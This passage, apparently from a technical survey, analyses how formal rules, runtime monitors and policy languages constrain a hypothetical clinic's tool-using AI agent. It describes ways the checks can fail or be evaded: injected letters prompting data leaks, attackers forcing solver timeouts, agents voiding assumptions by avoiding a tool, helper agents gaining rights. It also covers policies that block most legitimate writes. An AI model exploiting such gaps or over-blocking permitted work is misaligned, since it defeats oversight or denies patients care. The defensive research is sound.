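Mondl and colleagues have a rule of the same form for allergies. It forbids a medication order unless an attribute called `user_confirmed_allergy_check` is true. Their program sets this attribute when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern with words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none". The attribute isn't tied to a patient or a drug. Another rule limits each session to one patient, so a confirmation can't carry over to somebody else, but one confirmation still covers every drug the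 agent orders. If a hospital dropped the one-patient rule so that the agent could work through a whole ward, the allergy rule would become weaker even though nobody had edited it.

Other attributes in the same system avoid this weakness. One of them indicates whether the agent has already retrieved the patient named in the current call. The program compares the call with the trace and passes only the result to Cedar, which is how `checked` should work.

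### Rules that contradict each other

Suppose a privacy officer adds a rule that the agent may check interactions only for a drug it has already prescribed. With the short version of R2, the clinic now has:

> G(prescribe → O check) and G(check → O prescribe)

Neither call can come first, so the agent can never make either of them. A satisfiability check will not detect this problem, because a run that only reads patient files obeys both rules. The clinic can test whether some run obeys the rules and also includes a prescription by adding F prescribe to the specification and checking again. It should repeat this for every tool that the agent is supposed to use.

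Mondl and colleagues use Cedar's analysis tools to find contradictory policies and policies that have no effect. These tools would miss the privacy officer's mistake because they examine one request at a time. If the monitor exports `checked` and `prescribed` as attributes, the analysis can find a request in which both are true and report that the policies allow it, even though no run can produce such a request.

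A specification can also be consistent but so strict that it blocks nearly everything. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the ordinary tasks in MedAgentBench through their policies. In one set of 300 runs, 86 tried to write to a patient's record, and the policies blocked 85 of these, although the agents had already worked under another team's hand-written safeguards. Two rules that require the user's confirmation before a write caused the most denials in the study, 416 each. Mondl and colleagues present the high denial rate as a sign that their policies cover more of the written policy. But an agent in a recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so the replay doesn't show whether a live agent could complete its tasks under these rules.

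### Rules that leave the agent stuck

R4 requires the agent to do something later, which another rule may forbid. Suppose the clinic sends orders for controlled drugs on paper and forbids the agent to notify the pharmacy of them electronically. The agent then prescribes oxycodone. The monitor for R4 reports that a notification is due, which isn't a violation, and the monitor for the new rule reports that the agent has obeyed it so far. Both reports are correct, so separate monitors would allow the prescription, even though no continuation after it can satisfy both rules.

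A monitor that checks the rules together would refuse the call. Agent-C does this by giving its solver the trace, the proposed call and the whole specification, and checking whether some continuation satisfies every rule. Combining the automata for the individual rules gives the same answer, although the combined automaton can be very large.

Even this joint test can let an agent run into a dead end. Suppose the clinic adds a rule about allergies:

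- **R5.** Before notifying the pharmacy, the agent must have read the patient's allergies successfully.

If `notify_pharmacy` takes the patient and the drug as arguments, Agent-C can express both R5 and a version of R4. Suppose the agent prescribes amoxicillin without having read the allergies. Agent-C allows this because the agent can still satisfy both rules if `read_allergies` works and the notification follows. But if the allergy database then goes down, R4 requires a notification that R5 forbids.

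The joint test is too permissive because it lets the solver choose what the tools return. The solver can still find a compliant continuation in which the next call to `read_allergies` succeeds, however many have failed. Meanwhile, the runtime blocks every attempt to notify the pharmacy. After a fixed number of failed attempts to produce a compliant call, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's input. If the model then stops trying, the run ends with an error and the pharmacy doesn't know about the prescription.

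The clinic needs a specification that is realizable as well as satisfiable. A specification is satisfiable if some trace obeys all the rules. It is realizable if the agent has a strategy that obeys all the rules whatever the tools return and whatever the users ask for. A strategy is a choice of next step for every possible trace so far. Kamath and colleagues also considered requiring that every continuation comply, but that would be too strict, because almost any run can still go wrong later. Realizability is stricter than satisfiability but less strict than that requirement, and deciding it generally takes much more computation than deciding satisfiability.

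In this example, the clinic can repair the specification by requiring the allergy check before `prescribe` instead of before `notify_pharmacy`. If the database is down, the agent can't prescribe, so the duty to notify never arises. In general, it helps to put the steps that may fail before the step that creates the duty.

Reordering doesn't help if `notify_pharmacy` itself fails. If R4 requires the pharmacy to acknowledge the message, the rule isn't realizable, because no agent can guarantee an acknowledgement. The clinic could instead require either an acknowledgement or an entry on a list that staff work through, provided the list is on a system that stays up when the connection to the pharmacy fails.

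### Rules that say more than their author meant

Suppose the clinic wants the agent to read the patient's file, then check interactions, and then prescribe. There are three obvious ways to write this:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| G(prescribe → O check) ∧ G(check → O read) | The file before every check, even if no prescription follows |
| G(prescribe → O check) ∧ G(prescribe → O read) | Both before prescribing, in either order |
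| G(prescribe → O(check ∧ O read)) | The file, then a check, before prescribing |

The first formula is the kind of chain that Kamath and colleagues call too restrictive. The second lets the agent check before it has any information about the patient. Only the third is right, but Agent-C can't express it because it nests one temporal operator inside another.

Kamath and colleagues' example of such a chain contains a second mistake. They want to require tool P₀ and then P₁ before P₂, and write one `Before` rule for P₀ and P₁ and one for P₁ and P₂. In their language the first argument is the restricted tool, so these rules instead require P₂ before P₁ and P₁ before P₀. Swapping the arguments corrects the order, but the chain is still too strict.

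### Rules with different responses

Intersecting the rules determines which calls may run, but not what should happen when a call is blocked. If a dose is too high, one rule might require stopping the run while another requires asking the physician. The program can resolve this conflict by ranking the responses, for example by giving stopping priority over asking.

Rules that change a call are harder to combine. Suppose rule A lowers any dose above the limit to the limit, and rule B rejects any dose that differs from the physician's order. The physician orders 4,000 mg of amoxicillin a day, and the limit is 3,000 mg. If A runs first, it lowers the dose to 3,000 mg and B rejects the call. If B runs first, it allows the call because the dose matches the order. A then lowers the dose, and the patient gets 3,000 mg instead of the 4,000 mg ordered. The outcome depends on the order of the rules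 because B checks the dose only once, either before or after A changes it. To prevent this, the program has to test every changed call against all the rules again.

Security researchers worked on this problem for ordinary software long before language models used tools. *A Calculus for Composing Security Policies* (2002) describes a language that combines policies with "and" and "or" operators, and in which a policy's monitor can change a program's actions as well as stop the program. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) presents a system for Java programs in which each policy has two kinds of method. A query method receives the action the program is about to take and returns a suggestion for handling it. Other methods update the policy's records when the system follows a suggestion. A larger policy can therefore query several smaller ones and choose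 between their suggestions before any records change.

The clinic needs the same separation. Suppose each interaction check covers one prescription, and the monitor for R2 marks it as used as soon as the runtime checks whether a call is allowed. If R1 then blocks the call because the dose is too high, R2 will block a second attempt at a lower dose, even though the agent hasn't prescribed anything. To avoid this, the clinic's runtime updates its records only after the call has run.

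Some rules require the runtime to make calls itself, such as notifying the pharmacy if the agent hasn't. Other rules may apply to those calls too. *PoCo*, a later policy language, lets policies react to the actions that other policies require and includes a way to resolve conflicts between policies.

### Contracts between components

The example so far assumes that one team writes all the rules and one runtime enforces them. In practice, different organizations run the record system, the interaction checker and the pharmacy's software. Each can offer an assume-guarantee contract, which states what its component guarantees if certain assumptions about the component's surroundings hold. The approach goes back at least to Jones (1983). *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) cites that work as one of the most closely related to its own.

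The `prescribe` tool might guarantee that no prescription takes a patient's total above the limit. It assumes that the table of limits is correct and that nobody else edits the chart during the transaction. The database guarantees the second assumption by blocking other edits. Somebody at the clinic has to guarantee that the table is correct, and writing the contract down makes it obvious if nobody does. Contracts also make components easier to replace. A new interaction checker can replace the old one if it guarantees at least as much and assumes no more.

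Contracts go wrong when two components rely on each other in a circle. Suppose the clinic's system copies medication lists from the pharmacy, and the pharmacy copies them from the clinic:

- Clinic: if the pharmacy's list is correct, the clinic's list is correct.
- Pharmacy: if the clinic's list is correct, the pharmacy's list is correct.

The two contracts don't guarantee that both lists are correct. If both lists leave out patient 17's warfarin, neither assumption holds, so neither contract is broken, and `check_interactions` then reports no problem with amoxicillin.

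The argument becomes valid if it follows the order of events, with the updates numbered and each contract guaranteeing that one list is correct after update n + 1 if the other was correct after update n. If somebody also confirms both lists at the start, they stay correct by the same kind of induction that proved R1. The cardiologist's edits also change the lists, so they need a contract.

This repair works for safety properties, where a violation has to happen at some first step, but it doesn't always work for liveness properties. Suppose the clinic promises to eventually notify the pharmacy if the pharmacy confirms it has the drug, and the pharmacy promises to eventually confirm if the clinic notifies it. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. To prevent this, one of them has to promise to act without waiting for the other.

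### Safe tools in unsafe chains

Suppose the clinic gives its agent a `send_email` tool for appointment reminders. The agent can't leak a file with `get_patient` alone, and it can't use `send_email` to leak a file it hasn't read. With both tools, it can email a patient's file to a stranger, and none of R1 to R4 forbids it.

Spera reduces the problem to three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can reach f. Write cl(A) for everything that a system can reach from the capabilities in A. Then:

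> cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each capability is safe alone, but the two together are unsafe. Spera calls this a proof that safety is non-compositional. It is consistent with the earlier result that safety properties survive intersection, because the two results are about different operations. Combining rules takes the intersection of the allowed traces, which removes possibilities, while combining tools takes the union of what they can do, which adds possibilities, as a new permit does. Spera's example shows that approving each tool separately is not enough to establish that the collection is safe. A rule about the whole trace, such as one that forbids emailing patient data to outsiders, can still prevent the leak.

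The mathematics isn't new, as Spera acknowledges, and his data don't show how often the danger occurs. He examined 900 recorded tool sequences from two benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended jointly on several earlier ones. Most such steps are probably harmless, like booking a trip after finding both a flight and a hotel. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with more direct evidence. That study tested 20 open-source agent applications with automatically generated inputs and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 required more than one tool.

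Schneider and colleagues attach a security policy to every tool and combine the policies before a session starts. For each part of the policy, the session gets the most restrictive value:

| Part of the policy | Value for the whole session |
|---|---|
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting |
| Sensitivity of the data: public, internal, confidential or restricted | The highest level |
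| Ban on sending data outside | Applies if any tool has it |
| Network zones where the tool may run | Only the zones that all tools share |
| Maximum length of a session | The shortest |

Adding a tool can therefore only tighten these limits. The system rejects a set of tools if they have no zone in common, or if the set combines confidential data with a tool that sends data outside. It has to check the whole set rather than just each pair, because three tools that may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} have no zone common to all three, even though each pair shares one.

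The system would probably reject the clinic's agent. `get_patient` handles confidential data, and `notify_pharmacy` sends data outside the clinic if the pharmacy is a separate business. The policy forbids this combination, even though sending prescriptions to the pharmacy is part of the agent's job, because the policy's rules cannot allow specific data to go to a specific recipient.

Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 sample policies. By default, the system also rejects combinations of tools with different sensitivity levels, and it blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. Without that requirement, it blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures depend on the sample policies, and many of the combinations may be ones no agent would need, so they don't measure how much useful work the system prevents. A second stage tracks the sensitivity of the data the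 agent actually reads and ends the session before confidential data can leave, but the researchers demonstrated it on only three scenarios.

Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that an organization can recover from blocking too much but not from a leak. This argument is less convincing in a clinic, where a blocked action may delay a patient's antibiotic. They also suggest splitting long workflows into shorter sessions, each with its own limits. That helps only if data keep their labels between sessions. Otherwise an agent could save a patient's file in one session and email it in the next.

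*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the limits to individual pieces of data. Each value carries a list of the places where it may go, and when the agent combines several values, the result may go only where all of them may. Suppose a patient's file may go only to the chart and the pharmacy, and a public drug guide may go anywhere. A summary of both may go only to the chart and the pharmacy, so the clinic's agent can do its job but can't email the summary to a stranger. The guarantee holds only if the tools are described correctly, and it covers only data movements visible to the system's proxy.

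The most dangerous combinations often involve three things: text from an untrusted source, private data and a way to send something out. If the clinic removes any one of them, a malicious letter can't make the agent mail out a patient's file. *Unsafe Only in Combination* builds matched versions of existing security tests to measure how much riskier such elements are together than separately. It also describes a shield with a weighted list of unsafe combinations. When a call would complete one, the shield looks for the least disruptive change that makes the call safe. Across three benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.03% without a defense to 1.18% with the shield. The shield has the same limit as any other specification, since it can recognize only the combinations its model includes.

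### Whether agent specifications lack composition standards

Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that no standards exist for combining specifications of AI systems. They looked at agent frameworks, policy languages, published rules for model behavior and applications of formal methods. By their account, these have no shared vocabulary, design principles, composition standards or governance practices, whereas software engineering, database design and cryptography have all four.

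The claim is too strong as stated. The paper praises Cedar for its exact semantics and its way of combining policies, yet enters "None" for the whole field. It also cites none of the work on composing monitors or on assume-guarantee contracts, which had produced operators for combining policies decades earlier. Its evidence is a list of the systems considered, and it leaves a structured survey with published criteria to a later paper. The paper says that overlooked work meeting its four criteria would prove the claim wrong, and such work exists for composition within a single language.

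They are right about combining specifications across languages, because no common format lets the clinic combine a Cedar policy, an Agent-C rule and one of Schneider and colleagues' tool policies into a single specification. A developer has to connect them with custom code, as with the `checked` attribute. The vocabulary differs too. For example, `Before` takes its arguments in opposite orders in Agent-C and AgentLTL. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rank enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the most important open problems. This suggests that methods for combining rules across steps are still immature.

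Kumar and Jha propose that specifications from different teams should normally combine by conjunction, the logical form of intersection. Named rules would resolve the conflicts where conjunction doesn't work, and a compiler would reject inconsistent combinations before anyone uses them. They also want each term to mean the same thing in every specification, which would prevent the confusion between daily doses and doses per tablet. Conflict detection is still unfinished in their prototype, which is for agents that load data into warehouses. Such a compiler could catch the privacy officer's contradiction if it tested whether the agent can still prescribe. It could find the dead end between R4 and R5 only if its input also specified that `read_allergies` can fail, so a standard for composition would have to describe the tools' behavior as well as the rules.

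## What each kind of rule costs to check

The clinic's monitor enforces R2 by looking up a stored bit before each prescription. A program that finds the dead end between R4 and R5 has to consider every way the tools might fail. People call both jobs "checking the specification", but the lookup takes almost no computation, while the search can become impossible in practice as the rules get longer.

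### Five questions about a specification

| Question | Usual name | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Does this finished trace obey the rules? | Trace checking | Auditing yesterday's log |
| Does the next call break a rule? | Monitoring | Deciding whether to release a prescription |
| Do all runs of a model obey the rules? | Model checking | Testing a workflow before anyone uses it |
| Does any trace obey all the rules? | Satisfiability | Finding the privacy officer's contradiction |
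| Can the agent always obey, whatever the tools and users do? | Realizability | Finding the dead end between R4 and R5 |

An audit covers one trace, and model checking covers every run of one model. Satisfiability checking covers every possible trace, and realizability checking also covers every way the agent could react to every possible result.

Monitoring is harder than it looks because it can require solving a satisfiability problem about the rest of the run. For example, to refuse the oxycodone order that the agent is not allowed to report electronically, the monitor has to decide whether any continuation of the trace obeys all the rules.

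### Monitoring rules about the past

Rules about the past are cheap to monitor. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe a program, developed at NASA, that turns a past-time formula into monitoring code. It numbers the parts of the formula and computes their values from the smallest part up. The short version of R2, prescribe → O check, has four parts: the whole formula (0), prescribe (1), O check (2) and check (3). For each call after the first, the generated code would do this:

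```
now[3] ← this call is check_interactions
now[2] ← now[3] or pre[2]
now[1] ← this call is prescribe
now[0] ← not now[1] or now[2]
if now[0] is false, report a violation
pre ← now
```

The array `pre` holds the values from the previous call. For n calls and a formula whose parts are numbered 0 to m, the running time is proportional to n·m, and the memory is 2(m + 1) bits. R2 takes 8 bits for a run of any length. The code reads only one old value, `pre[2]`, so an optimized version needs only one bit.

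The clinic would have to change two details of Havelund and Roşu's code. First, a monitor that blocks calls must skip the last line when it refuses one, or the refused call would count as part of the past. Second, "previously φ" must be false on the first call of a run, as the operator Y is in the clinic's formulas, whereas Havelund and Roşu give it φ's current value. Without this change, if a run opens with a prescription, the code treats that prescription as already outstanding before the call. An audit of the deadline "notify the pharmacy before issuing the next prescription" would then report a violation that never happened.

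Every safety property can be written as a rule about the past. Rosu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, proved that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "at every point, the trace so far satisfies P". But P can be any condition on finite traces, including conditions about even-numbered prescriptions that LTL can't express.

Future operators add little to the time an audit takes, because a program can evaluate the formula backwards from the last call, again in about n·m steps. A live monitor can't work backwards. Suppose a pharmacist must review every prescription exactly 20 calls after the agent issues it. The monitor must record which of the last 20 calls were prescriptions. This record takes 20 bits, but an automaton needs a separate state for each possible combination, or 2²⁰ (about a million) states.

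### Bits and states

The same gap between bits and states appears when a developer combines rules. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) compiles ordering rules for agent workflows into automata. A rule that forbids a call takes two states. A rule that one call must follow another takes three, or k + 2 if the call must follow within k steps. Joining two rules with "and" or "or" multiplies their state counts.

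Suppose the clinic requires ten different lookups before any prescription, such as allergies, interactions and kidney function. Each lookup gets its own rule in the style of R2, with the states "not done", "done" and "violated". Ten separate monitors need ten bits. A single automaton needs a state for every combination of lookups done so far, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, plus one for violations. Multiplying the three-state automata instead gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and 58,025 of them only record which rules the agent has broken.

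Agentproof checks a workflow before it runs by searching pairs of workflow nodes and automaton states. The search visits at most |V|·|Q| pairs, where V is the set of nodes and Q is the set of states. With 5,000 nodes and 1,024 states, the limit is about five million pairs. Today's workflows need far fewer. Xavier and colleagues used 5,000 nodes only in a synthetic test. Their 18 example workflows have 5 to 12 nodes, and the largest search visited 24 pairs.

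Even for 5,000 nodes, the big search is unnecessary. Every run obeys all ten rules exactly when each rule holds on every run, so ten separate searches of at most 10,000 pairs each, or at most 100,000 in total, give the same answer. This shortcut works for auditing and model checking when the rules are joined by "and". It fails for "or", because every run may obey rule A or rule B even though some runs break A and others break B. It also fails for satisfiability and realizability. For example, each half of the privacy officer's contradiction allows plenty of prescriptions, but together they forbid them all.

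### Checking all runs and finding contradictions

Model checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic (LTL). Sistla and Clarke published the original proof in 1985, and Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) restate the result in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. All known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

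Model checking time grows exponentially only with the length of the formula, so short rules like R2 cause no trouble. The size of the model is usually the problem, even though time grows only in proportion to it. A model that tracks 20 independent yes-or-no facts can have a million states before any rules are added.

Contradictions can be easier to find in simpler formulas. *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (Bauland, Schneider and colleagues) summarizes Sistla and Clarke's result that satisfiability is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the temporal operators. With only "eventually" and "always", it is NP-complete, which means that a satisfiable formula has a trace short enough to check quickly, though finding it may take long. Adding "until" makes the problem PSPACE-complete. Bauland and colleagues show that restricting "and", "or"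 and "not" can also make satisfiability easier to decide.

Writing the rules in the past tense lets the clinic monitor them with little computation, but it doesn't make it easier to check that they are consistent. If we reverse a trace, "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". A past-time formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when its future-time mirror image is, and checking either one takes the same effort.

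### Whether the agent can always obey

An agent that does nothing obeys R1 to R5, so a strategy for obeying them always exists at the start of a run. The clinic also needs the agent to have a way to obey the rules after every trace that the monitor allows, no matter what the tools return.

For R4 and R5 we can work this out by hand. Consider one patient and one drug, and suppose that `notify_pharmacy` always works but `read_allergies` may keep failing:

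| Allergies read | Notification due | Can the agent still obey? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes, by stopping |
| yes | no | yes, by stopping |
| yes | yes | yes, by notifying the pharmacy |
| no | yes | no |

The last row is a dead end, and the monitor should refuse any call that leads there. A program can therefore derive the repair the clinic found earlier by hand, which is to read the allergies before prescribing. If `notify_pharmacy` could also keep failing, the third row would change to "no" as well, and the monitor would refuse every prescription.

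Computer scientists treat this as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The program starts from the lost positions and works backwards, adding each position from which the agent can't avoid reaching one of them. For rules like these, this takes time roughly proportional to the number of positions and moves, so it is fast once someone has listed the positions.

Turning LTL formulas into such a list takes the most computation. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner proved that building a strategy from an LTL formula can take doubly exponential time. Pnueli (2006) explains in *Synthesis of Designs* where the two exponents come from. A program first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may guess how the run will continue and can be exponentially larger than the formula. An agent can't guess the future, so the program then has to make the automaton deterministic, which can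 add another exponential. If the resulting automaton had exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n, it would have about four billion states at length 5 and about 18 billion billion at length 6.

Some specifications are that hard. According to *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, the synthesis problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The chapter also notes that the first attempts at synthesis assumed a cooperative environment, which reduced the problem to satisfiability. Agent-C's joint test makes the same assumption by letting the solver choose what the tools return. This removes at least one exponential from the running time, but it causes the test to miss the dead end.

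Pnueli distinguishes specifications that contradict themselves from those that require clairvoyance. The rule "Prescribe today if and only if the pharmacy will report the drug in stock tomorrow" requires clairvoyance. Many traces satisfy it, but an agent could follow it only by knowing tomorrow's report in advance.

Past-time rules make realizability easier to check. A monitor with k bits is already deterministic and has at most 2ᵏ states, so there is no second exponential blowup. For ten lookups, the game has about a thousand positions, multiplied by the number of tool states the program must track.

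Restricting the form of the specification can also reduce the computation needed. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) credits the growth of the field partly to the discovery of fragments with efficient algorithms. The best known, GR(1), consists of assumptions about the system's surroundings and guarantees by the system. Both may contain starting conditions, rules about a single step, and conditions that must hold again and again. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a program can solve such a specification in time proportional to at most the cube of the number of states. GR(1) therefore avoids the long running times caused by long formulas, but large systems can still be slow to solve because twenty yes-or-no variables already give about a million states.

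R4 fits this form if the clinic tracks outstanding notifications in a variable and requires it to be empty again and again. GR(1) describes endless runs, so the model has to treat the end of a run as a state that repeats forever. If the clinic assumes that "calls to `read_allergies` succeed again and again", an agent can make the assumption false by never calling the tool, and then it no longer has to meet its requirements. "The allergy database is available again and again" is a safer assumption because the agent can't affect it.

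### Rules about patients and drugs

The results so far apply to rules with a fixed number of yes-or-no predicates. The clinic's version of R2 covers every patient and every drug, and its monitor keeps one bit for each pair. With 20 patients and 10 drugs, it needs 200 bits, while a single automaton for all the pairs would need 2²⁰⁰ states. If new patients can arrive, no fixed number of bits is enough.

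No algorithm can avoid this growth. The agent may have checked any of n pairs, and its next call may be a prescription for any of them. If two traces contain checks for different sets of pairs, some prescription is allowed after one trace and forbidden after the other, so the monitor's memory must differ between them. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of checked pairs, and telling them apart takes n bits. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) also discusses formulas for which no method can avoid growth.

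Memory growth can still be modest. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for safety rules that quantify over unlimited data and combine past operators with time-limited future operators. Under an additional restriction, its memory use is at most polynomial in the number of different data values seen so far. The monitor also discards anything that can't affect a later verdict, as the paper's full version explains. A monitor for the clinic's R2 can do the same, because a change to a patient's medication list cancels all of that patient's checks.

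Checking time limits takes extra memory. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) notes that a monitor for timed operators has to store sets of time intervals that vary in size, whereas an untimed operator needs a single value. How much the monitor stores depends on the time window in the rule. If a notification is due within 30 minutes of each prescription, and any notification covers all outstanding prescriptions, the monitor only needs to time the oldest outstanding one. But if the nurse must measure blood pressure between 10 and 30 minutes after each dose, a measurement may be late enough for one dose and too early for the next, so the monitor needs a timestamp for every dose.

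According to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), no fixed amount of memory is enough in general for rules of this second form unless the number of events in a given time is limited. If an agent makes at most one call a second, for example, the monitor needs to store at most 1,800 timestamps for a 30-minute window.

Some questions about these rules are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer all of them correctly. Bauer and colleagues proved this for monitoring first-order LTL. Their monitor is sound but incomplete, so its verdicts are correct but it may miss a violation that has become inevitable. Monitoring can also be undecidable when rules only add and compare numbers. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTL on finite traces with linear arithmetic that can relate values at different steps, and shows that monitoring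 is undecidable in general but decidable for several classes of rules. The general case is undecidable because the rules can describe counters. One rule can require a number to go up by one at the next call, and another can test whether it is zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt.

R2 avoids all this because it depends only on past events and the proposed call, which supplies the patient, the drug and the dose. The monitor never has to work out whether a future call with suitable values exists.

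### What Agent-C's solver can decide

Agent-C passes its rules to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true. The rule language includes addition, multiplication, string length, concatenation and substring tests, and the resulting formulas also quantify over positions in the trace. Kamath and colleagues describe the check as a sound decision procedure, but no procedure can decide every specification that the language allows.

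An `Exists` rule can require a future call whose arguments are whole numbers that solve a given polynomial equation. In 1970 Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists, so no checker can always decide whether such a rule can be satisfied. The same question is decidable for real numbers, and so is whole-number arithmetic that uses only addition and comparison. Equations between concatenated strings are also decidable, but statements that mix "for all strings" with "there is a string" are not.

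When Z3 can't settle a formula, it may return "unknown" or run until Agent-C's two-minute limit. Agent-C releases a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", so it treats "unknown" like a proven violation. This is safe, but it can block legitimate calls, and the model then has to propose another. If the runtime allowed five attempts, the solver alone could take ten minutes over one prescription. If the solver returns "unknown" at the end of a run, Agent-C ends with an error even if the agent obeyed every rule.

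If a developer instead blocked only the calls that the solver had proved forbidden, every "unknown" result would let a call through, and an attacker could try to make the formula too hard for the solver to decide.

The hard cases arise when the solver has to find values for calls that haven't happened, which most of the clinic's rules should never require. Suppose R1 sets a limit based on body weight by multiplying milligrams per kilogram by kilograms. Both numbers are on file when the agent proposes the call, so the solver only has to compute 50 × 60 and compare the result with the dose.

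Specifications built only from `Before` and `Forall` with "and" and "or" don't need a solver. These rules restrict calls but never require one, so if any continuation of the trace obeys them, stopping immediately does too. An ordinary program can decide each proposed call by evaluating the rules on the trace, and the answer is never "unknown". The solver is useful for `After`, `Exists` and `Seq`, where the agent may still have to make a call. The clinic could therefore evaluate R1, R2 and R3 directly and use the solver only for rules that require calls.

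### Datalog, Cedar and changing permissions

The Datalog rules that trace the origin of data are recursive but safe to evaluate at run time. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, and for a fixed policy it takes time polynomial in the number of facts. Both guarantees hold because the rules can only combine existing values, not create new numbers or strings, so eventually there is nothing left to derive.

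The number of facts grows with the length of the run. FORGE links each message from the model to every message in its input, so the number of links grows with the square of that length. If each of 100 messages depends on all earlier ones, there are 4,950 links. FORGE also lets policies call outside code, for example to process strings or run a classifier. Datalog's guarantee doesn't cover that code, which could take too long or never finish.

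Analyzing a recursive policy in advance is harder than evaluating it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lists checks for redundant rules and for contradictions between permissions and denials, but says they are not always complete for recursive policies. Whether some run of any length breaks a recursive policy is undecidable in general, because recursive rules with negation can simulate a computer program for as many steps as the run has events.

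Cedar omits recursion and loops and uses fixed-size integers to make this kind of analysis possible. Cutler and colleagues, who described the design in 2024, translate its policies exactly into a logic that a solver can decide. A clinic that rewrites its policies can therefore check whether the new version allows exactly the same requests as the old one, across all possible requests rather than only those in a test set.

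That analysis assumes fixed policies and doesn't cover how roles and permissions change over time, which can be much harder to predict. In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems that store each person's rights to each resource in a table. Commands can add or remove rights, and add new people and resources, if certain other rights are present. They proved it undecidable whether some sequence of commands could ever give somebody a particular right, because the table can serve as the memory of an arbitrary computer program.

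In the clinic, the equivalent question is whether an agent acting for a nurse could ever obtain the right to prescribe. The danger arises if agents can create helpers and pass rights on to them, and the helpers can do the same. Checking a single call only requires a lookup in the current table, so a monitor won't detect the problem until someone already has the right. If no command can create new people or resources, the table has finitely many possible contents and the question is decidable, though it can still be PSPACE-complete. If agents can narrow credentials but never widen them, the problem doesn't arise, because no helper can have more rights than the person who started the run.

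### Rules that compare runs

All the rules so far classify one trace at a time. Some requirements can't be written that way in any language. One is the earlier example, "What the agent prescribes to patient 17 doesn't depend on patient 23's file."

Suppose an agent's decision to prescribe amoxicillin to patient 17 must not depend on whether patient 23's file contains A or B. An agent that always prescribes it meets this requirement, so any rule that checks single traces must allow both "A, amoxicillin" and "B, amoxicillin". An agent that never prescribes it also meets the requirement, so the rule must allow "A, nothing" and "B, nothing" too. The rule therefore allows every trace of an agent that prescribes amoxicillin only when the file contains A. That agent breaks the requirement, but the violation can't be detected from any single trace.

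Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements "hyperproperties" in 2008. A property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. Rules about averages, such as a limit on the average number of opioid prescriptions per run, are also hyperproperties.

A program can check the requirement about patient 23 on a model by running two copies of the model side by side and comparing them. This squares the number of states, so a workflow with 5,000 nodes gives 25 million pairs. Testing a real agent is harder because a language model's output is partly random, so two runs with the same files may differ. A tester has to run the agent many times with each file and compare how often it prescribes the drug.

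The clinic can instead enforce a stricter rule on single traces. If the agent may open only one patient's file per session and keeps no memory between sessions, it can't use another patient's file. Similarly, the Datalog rules about origin block an action whenever outside data might have influenced it. Both substitutes also block some harmless runs, such as one where the agent reads two files but ignores one.

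### Choosing a language

The comparison below shows how much computation it takes to check fixed rules, where n is the number of calls in the trace and m is the size of the formula. "Undecidable" applies to the language as a whole, with unlimited data and runs of any length.

| Language | Finished trace | Next call | All runs of a model | Some trace obeys | Agent can always obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
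| Cedar, with fixed permissions | one decision per call | one decision | one decision per possible call | decidable | yes, by making no call |
| Past-time LTL | about n·m steps | about m steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | exponential |
| LTL with future operators | about n·m steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | doubly exponential, less for GR(1) |
| First-order LTL | polynomial | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
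| Datalog | polynomial | polynomial | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

For LTL with future operators, a developer can also build the automaton in advance, so that checking each call takes only one lookup. This moves the computation to the construction step, and the automaton may be enormous.

A developer should pick the weakest language that can state the rule, and the facts the rule depends on usually determine which language that is. R1 and R3 need only the proposed call, the caller and the current records, so a precondition or a Cedar policy is enough. R2 depends on earlier calls, so it needs past-time logic. Its quantifiers don't make checking harder because the proposed call fixes their values. The rule against orders hidden in letters requires tracing where data came from through chains of any length, which justifies Datalog.

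R4 is the only one of the four rules that concerns the future. The clinic can state a deadline in past-time logic or test for outstanding prescriptions when the agent tries to finish. Neither requires a general solver, which the clinic would need only to find out in advance whether R4 conflicts with other rules.

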